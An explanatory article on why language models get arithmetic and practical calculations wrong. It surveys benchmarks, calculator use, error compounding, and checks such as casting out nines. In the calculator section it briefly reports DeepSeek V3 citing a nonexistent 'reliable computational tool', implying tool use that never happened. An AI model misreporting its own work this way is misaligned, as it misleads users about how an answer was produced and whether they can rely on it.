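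The study also presented the same 10,000 problems in several forms, including typed numerals, pictures and, for some models, recorded speech. In separate checks, the models read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so misreading explains few of the failures. Speech made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's results. Some models found pictures of numbers written out in words harder. With these pictures, the load at which accuracy fell to 50% dropped from 69 to 61 for GPT-5.4 and from 70 to 51 for Grok 4.20.

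Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on any form of the test up to a load of 100, so the researchers gave it harder problems. It began to fail at a load of around 360, as in 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. But it wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models, and took over an hour for each form while the others took minutes. We can't tell how much of its lead comes from a better model and how much from the extra output.

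Extra training on written working can make a model less accurate, as happened in a further experiment with the two Qwen models. Balter and colleagues trained each model on about 850 worked examples of a single method (column multiplication, splitting a number into parts, or rounding and then adjusting), then tested 144 problems with each method. For the smaller model, 1 wrong answer became right and 113 right answers became wrong. For the larger, 4 became right and 117 became wrong. Training on the general format of worked examples, with no particular method, also did much more harm than good, so the artificial examples may be to blame rather than the methods. By comparison, Goat, which learned to multiply by splitting numbers into parts, was trained on about a million problems.

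### Long runs of small additions

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models with and without written working on a task that needs many small additions. Each model got a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "alone" is worth 46 and "adult" 84, the total goes from 0 to 46 to 130.

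Sinha and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. When the models had to answer directly, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of keeping a correct total for 15 turns. Larger models lasted for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking. The researchers did not fit a scaling law, because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

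Size can matter so much here because a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the number of steps a model can complete without error. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it has an even chance of completing H = ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without error. That is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. The second model can handle a task ten times longer, although a test of single additions would barely distinguish the two.

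The models did worse than the formula predicts because they became less accurate as they went on. The researchers counted a turn as right if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes didn't automatically lower later scores. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. With an entirely correct history, models of over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. When the history contained mistakes, these models made more of their own, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call "self-conditioning" and that greater size did not eliminate.

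Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Prompting the Gemma 3 models to write out their steps did not prevent the problem, so the training probably mattered as well as the working itself. The text given to the reasoning models on later turns also left out their earlier working, which may have helped them treat each turn independently.

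Written working helped most when a single turn named many words. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words a model could handle in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without working, no model they tested managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). With written working, DeepSeek-R1, which is based on DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100.

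| Model, with reasoning | Words handled in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Written working thus achieved what using about 30 times as many parameters, in Kimi K2 rather than Qwen3-32B, did not. Size still mattered when models could write out their steps, since larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models again lasted longer than smaller ones when each turn named ten words.

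The extra computation also explains only part of the benefit of written working. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B produce many direct answers, using about as many tokens in total as its written working had, and took the most common answer. This helped only slightly. Each line of written working can use the result of the line before, which separate direct answers can't do.

However, the task only partly tests arithmetic. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to add two numbers or only had to look one up. When they received each number directly and kept a running total, their accuracy fell much more slowly than in the full task. Many of the failures therefore came from looking up numbers while keeping track of the total, as someone would when adding up a column of expenses from a long document.

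### Exact working from a small model

Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, as would be expected if earlier mistakes cause later ones. Hiding the earlier turns works for a running total because the latest total contains everything required for the next step.

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad is an extreme version of this idea. A 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model is shown only three squares of a worksheet at a time. When adding numbers, these squares hold the carry and the two digits in a column, and the model outputs the column's total. A conventional program then writes down the result, moves to the next column and shows the model three new squares. The carry square can be blank or 1, and each digit square can be blank or hold any of ten digits, so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible cases.

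The operations, including multiplication, division and square roots, have 2,446 cases in total. The original model got 12 right, and after extra training it got them all right. Each step depends only on its three squares, so the trained model can do sums of any length without error. It solved all 220 problems in the comparison above, while the same model without the worksheet solved at most 23.

This guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary written working, where each step can also read the earlier ones. Mohsenvand proved that, for any finite set of tests, it is possible to construct a model of this kind that passes every test and then fails on a longer problem. A perfect score on 100-digit sums, however many are tested, therefore can't prove that a model will add every pair of 101-digit numbers correctly. The proof doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Sol or any other existing model will fail in this way.

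Sketchpad shows that exact arithmetic is possible without a large model or a separate calculator to compute the digits. But a conventional program organises much of the calculation, so the result is weak evidence of what a small language model can do on its own.

### What can still go wrong with a calculator

Most people who need an exact answer can more simply let the model call a calculator or write a short script. Python, for example, can add whole numbers of any length that fits in memory, and it follows the same procedure every time. The model no longer has to carry digits or keep columns aligned. According to Ni, help given while the model answers is among the most consistently effective remedies for models that are already trained.

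Test records from July 2026, published as *llm calculations v02*, show the difference on individual problems. Three older OpenAI models multiplied 345,715 by 1,567,153 with and without a calculator:

| Model | Without a calculator | With a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 541,935,228,195 | 541,788,299,395 |
| GPT-4 | 541,558,726,795 | 541,788,299,395 |
| GPT-4o mini | 541,052,195,195 | 541,788,299,395 |

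With the calculator, all three gave the correct product. Without it, their answers were within 0.14% of the product and had the right last two digits, with the usual errors in the middle. A calculator can also save tokens. On 1,234 × 567, gpt-oss-120b stopped after 256 tokens without giving an answer, but with the calculator it got the product right in 80. These are single attempts, so they don't measure the calculator's average benefit.

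Models don't always use a calculator when they have one. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, some of the remaining mistakes occurred because the model didn't run any. Mohsenvand tested how often the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model sent calculations to the worksheet during a conversation. With four examples in its prompt, the original model did so in 81% of the cases that called for it. Further training raised this to 99%. A model may also imply that it used a tool when it didn't. sanand0 found that DeepSeek V3 cited a "reliable computational tool" that didn't exist.

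Copying was the other cause of error that Bie and colleagues identified. To add two 100-digit numbers with a script, a model has to copy 200 digits into the script and about 100 digits of the result into its reply. If it copied each digit correctly 99.99% of the time, about 3% of the sums would still be wrong. Software can prevent errors in copying the result by inserting it into the reply directly.

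A harder problem is that the model may request the wrong calculation. Asked for the price of three dozen eggs at 20 cents each, it might send 3 × 20 to the calculator instead of 36 × 20, and the calculator will correctly return 60. Mohsenvand's trained model requested the right calculation for 92.8% of word problems, compared with 78.9% for the original model. When the calculation was already written out in a sentence, the trained model requested the right one 98.3% of the time.

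Exact arithmetic also didn't make this model better at word problems overall. On 1,069 GSM8K problems that Mohsenvand had not used during development, the version with extra training and access to the worksheet solved 49.1%, while the original solved 54.9% without it. The trained version did worse both on problems where it used the worksheet and on those where it didn't, so Mohsenvand concludes that the extra training weakened its reasoning. A larger model might choose calculations more reliably, but Mohsenvand tested only one size.

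The program can be wrong too. Above about 9 quadrillion, a 16-digit number, JavaScript's ordinary numbers can't represent every whole number exactly. The product of 987,654,321 and 123,456,789 has 18 digits, so JavaScript rounded it and sanand0's answer key was wrong. A model can call the right tool with the right numbers and copy the output exactly, but its answer will still be wrong if the script rounded the result.

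## Errors in everyday quantitative tasks

Even with a perfect calculator, a model can give someone the wrong figure for a pension or a drug dose. Before calculating, it has to interpret the question correctly, select the right rule or formula and pick out the right numbers. Suppose it gets those three steps right 90%, 90% and 95% of the time and the calculation right 99% of the time, each independently. Its answers will be right 76% of the time, and perfect arithmetic would raise that only to 77%. Tests of plain addition and multiplication measure only the calculation, so they predict errors in real work well only when the other steps are easy, as in adding up a column of figures.

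In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes one that asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". The real allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, was £20,000, but ChatGPT gave its advice without correcting the figure. Even correct arithmetic based on that figure would have given a wrong answer. For example, a year's interest on the full allowance at 5% would have come to £1,250 instead of £1,000.

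### Financial questions

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that AI models get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose chatbots give bad advice. Saturn asked each of 18 models 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and mortgages, repeating each question five times. The 57% is an average over 17 models, because Saturn left out one that its developer had since retired.

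| Models | Failed, all questions | Failed, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% | 88% |
| Free models | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best) | 39% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst) | 82% | 99% |

These rates count omissions as well as wrong numbers. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. A reply with the right sum of money failed if it left out a required deadline. Even a fairly good model would find this standard hard to meet. If a question has five required points and a model covers each of them 85% of the time, independently, only 44% of its answers will pass.

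The models failed 46% of the time on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. Across the whole test, 37.1% of failures were incomplete answers that fitted no other category, and 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% and out-of-date guidance 2.3%. All other mistakes, including calculation errors, made up the remaining 36% or so. Calculation errors were therefore the main fault in at most that share of failures, and probably in a smaller one.

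The most costly mistakes reported in Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* were all about rules, so better arithmetic would not have prevented them. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a pension tax rule wrong, which could have cost a saver £17,500. A Claude model invented a rule that graduates can stop repaying a student loan when they move abroad. A Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score, when it could.

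The hard questions combined several tax rules with precise figures. Answering them took more calculation than answering the easy ones, but it also meant applying more rules and covering more points, so the fall in the pass rate from 54% on easy questions to 12% on hard ones can't be attributed to arithmetic.

The study doesn't isolate model size either. Paid models failed 49% of the time and free ones 63%, but a paid model may be newer or reason for longer, as well as being larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest failure rate, at 73%, so Gemini 3.5 Flash, from a later generation but a lower product tier, did at least as well.

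### Medical formulas and household sums

Different kinds of error are easier to separate in medical calculations, because each calculation has a known formula and takes its numbers from a patient's record. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested models with *MedCalc-Bench*, a set of more than 1,000 questions that use 55 medical calculators. For each question, the model has to find the relevant values in a patient note.

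One standard formula estimates how fast the kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood. It multiplies 140 minus the patient's age by their weight in kilograms, divides by 72 times the creatinine level, and multiplies the result by 0.85 for women. For a 60-year-old woman who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL, the answer is 68 millilitres a minute. There are at least three ways to get it wrong:

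| Mistake | Answer |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the factor for women (wrong formula) | 80 |
| Using an old weight of 81 kg from the same note (misread record) | 76.5 |
| Slipping by one in the final multiplication (wrong arithmetic) | 69 |

For formulas like this one, MedCalc-Bench accepts any answer within 5% of the correct value, here from 64.6 to 71.4, so the slip would pass and the other two would fail. The test therefore shows little about exact arithmetic, but the tolerance is reasonable because the quantity is itself an estimate.

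The best model in the original study, GPT-4 without a calculator, got about 38% of the answers right when it wrote out its steps, and about 51% when the prompt also contained a solved example using the same formula. The example showed which formula to use and how, without changing the model's size or its skill at multiplying, so much of the improvement probably came from fewer mistakes in choosing and applying the formula. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its scores don't show how well current models would do.

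*The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), contains 500 practical problems in subjects such as finance, health, physics and statistics. Omni Calculator, the company behind the benchmark, runs a website of online calculators, so it stands to gain if chatbots do badly. It used those calculators to produce the correct answers. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored between 45% and 63%. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors, and calculation mistakes accounted for 33%.

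Rounding too early in a calculation can make the result wrong, while rounding only the final answer is often harmless. For example, the monthly payment on a £10,000 loan repaid over three years at 0.5% interest a month is 10,000 × 0.005 / (1 − 1/1.005³⁶), or £304.22. If a model rounds 1.005³⁶ from about 1.1967 to 1.20 and does everything else correctly, it will get £300.00. This is 1.4% too low, but as a round number it looks more plausible as a loan quotation than the correct figure. A short script avoids the problem by not rounding until the end.

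Saturn asked for advice, whereas each ORCA problem has a single numerical answer. This probably explains much of why the errors Saturn found were mainly missing information, while those on ORCA were mainly numerical mistakes. Someone calculating the monthly payment on a loan has more reason to worry about a model's arithmetic than someone deciding whether to take out the loan.

### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

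Most of these scores are averages, which don't show whether a model that gets a question right once will get it right again. Google DeepMind published a test of this, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The test has 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations that keep the same logic but change the wording, objects or layout.

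Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, some of them leading models and others from faster product tiers. The models had no web search and could not run code, as Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains. The researchers sampled six answers to each prompt and reported three main results:

- the share of single attempts that were right
- the share of families a model could solve when one success in four attempts was enough
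- the share of families it solved on every attempt, which takes 16 correct answers, four for each of the four prompts

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. All five solved every family at least once, but on average they solved only 85.8% of families on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single attempts right and 92.4% of families solved on every attempt.

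Astra's mistakes must have clustered in certain families. If they had been independent, about 30% of the families would have had at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.978^16 ≈ 0.30), but only roughly 7.6% did. Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong overall, or about 0.35 in every 16, so in the families where it made mistakes, it got four or five answers in 16 wrong on average. A user who asked one of those questions several times would probably notice that the answers disagreed.

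Weaker models were much less consistent. Kelly and colleagues plot results for 12 of the models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When one success was enough, all 12 solved between 98.5% and 100% of the families, so a test that allowed retries would barely distinguish them. When every attempt had to succeed, they solved between 18.6% and 92.4%.

The gap between product tiers is harder to attribute to size. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, scored 80.5% on every attempt, the lowest of the five leading models, which also included Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, scored 73.7%. Without parameter counts, we can't tell from these scores how consistency changes with model size.

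They also provide very little evidence about arithmetic. Only three of the 136 families (12 prompts) test general arithmetic, such as simple addition and sums of money. A model that failed all three families would lose 2.2 percentage points. A model that got all 72 sampled answers to those prompts right could still have an error rate of up to about 4% on such questions, assuming independent mistakes.

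Humanity's First Exam has 316 prompts with images and 228 with text alone, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. A model that detects only four of five mugs gives a wrong number, but the error is in perception, not arithmetic. More reasoning before the answer also helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

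The choice of questions makes models look less reliable than they would on a random sample of everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions on which a failure would seem absurd, but people made mistakes on them too. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, yet the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%, well below the best models' accuracy on single attempts.

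### A hundred calculations in a row

Much office work consists of many small calculations, and one wrong figure can spoil the whole result. Even if mistakes are independent, the chance of an entirely correct result falls quickly as the list grows:

| Accuracy of each calculation | 10 all right | 100 all right | 1,000 all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
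| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a model calculates each person's pay with 99% accuracy, a payroll of 100 people will contain one mistake on average. It has a 37% chance of containing none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. At 99.9% accuracy, about one payroll in ten will still contain an error. For 99 payrolls in 100 to be correct, the model can get only about one calculation in 10,000 wrong.

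Real mistakes are seldom independent. One can lead to another, as Sinha and colleagues found when models answered directly, so a long task can go worse than the table implies. Other mistakes recur in the same place. If a model always miscalculates the pay of one employee, who works an unusual shift pattern, and gets the other 99 right, its accuracy is 99% but no payroll is ever correct. If it instead misreads the whole spreadsheet in one month out of every hundred and makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is still 99%, but 99% of payrolls are correct. An average accuracy of 99% can therefore mean that anywhere from 0% to 99% of payrolls are correct, and the only way to find out is to test whole payrolls.

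Testing for very high accuracy takes far more problems than most people would try. If a model solves n independent problems without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is right at least 99.9% of the time therefore takes about 3,000 problems in a row without an error. Somebody who tries 20 sums and finds no mistakes has ruled out only error rates above about 14%.

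### When to estimate, when to use code and what to check

A model's estimate is good enough when any likely error would leave the decision unchanged. If the model estimates that a trip will cost £2,150, an error of 1% doesn't matter when the budget is £3,000, but it does when the budget is £2,160. Similarly, reporting a medical result of 68 as 69 may be harmless unless the treatment changes at 69.

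For invoices, payroll, tax and doses, where the exact figure matters, code should do the calculation. With a long list, it's safer to have the model write one script that processes every row than to ask it for 100 separate calculations, because each request is another chance to copy a number wrongly. A wrong formula in the script may make every row wrong, but checking a few varied rows by hand will probably reveal it. Code that handles money should count in whole pence or use a decimal number type, because floating-point numbers can introduce small errors. In Python, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004.

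Different checks catch different mistakes:

| Check | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the numbers and estimating the answer | misaligned columns, wrong units | near misses |
| Casting out nines (explained below) | a single missed carry | swapped digits, wrong inputs |
| Repeating the calculation in code | slips in arithmetic | wrong formulas, wrong inputs |
| Comparing the rule and the inputs with their source | outdated rules, misread figures | slips in arithmetic |

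Neither estimating the result, which is the most natural check, nor checking the last digit will catch most of the slightly wrong answers that models produce.

Casting out nines works better and needs only pencil and paper. It reduces each number to one digit by repeatedly adding its digits, counting a 9 as 0. For 4237 + 5487, the two numbers reduce to 7 and 6. Their sum, 13, reduces to 4. The correct total, 9724, also reduces to 4, but 9723 reduces to 3, so it must be wrong. The method compares remainders after division by 9. A missed carry changes the answer by a power of ten, which always leaves a remainder of 1, so the check catches any single missed carry.

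Casting out nines also works for multiplication, and would have caught ChatGPT's near miss on 71,786 × 21,638 in the MATH 401 test. Summing digits repeatedly reduces both numbers to 2, so the product should reduce to 4, but ChatGPT's answer reduces to 5. The check misses any error that is a multiple of 9, such as writing 9742 for 9724. For anyone with a spreadsheet open, repeating the calculation there is the better option.

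Asking the model again is a weaker check. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and Astra's results suggest that a good model's mistakes often vary between attempts. But a model that has learned the wrong ISA allowance may give the same wrong answer every time. A second model is not a fully independent check either. Herambourg and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to fail on the same problems, with correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65.

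For a question that depends on a tax rule or a medical formula, the most useful check comes before the calculation. Users can ask the model to state the formula, the date of the rule and every number it has taken from the documents, then compare these with an official source. In Saturn's test, wrong answers sounded as fluent and authoritative as right ones, so confident wording cannot replace this check.

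A larger or newer model may need fewer corrections, but the checks remain worthwhile. A larger model still lacks tax rules that changed after its training, or a patient's current weight when the record contains only an old one. People also tend to give better models more work. If a new model raises the accuracy of each calculation from 99% to 99.9%, but its user gives it 1,000 calculations instead of 100, the chance that all are right is still 37%.
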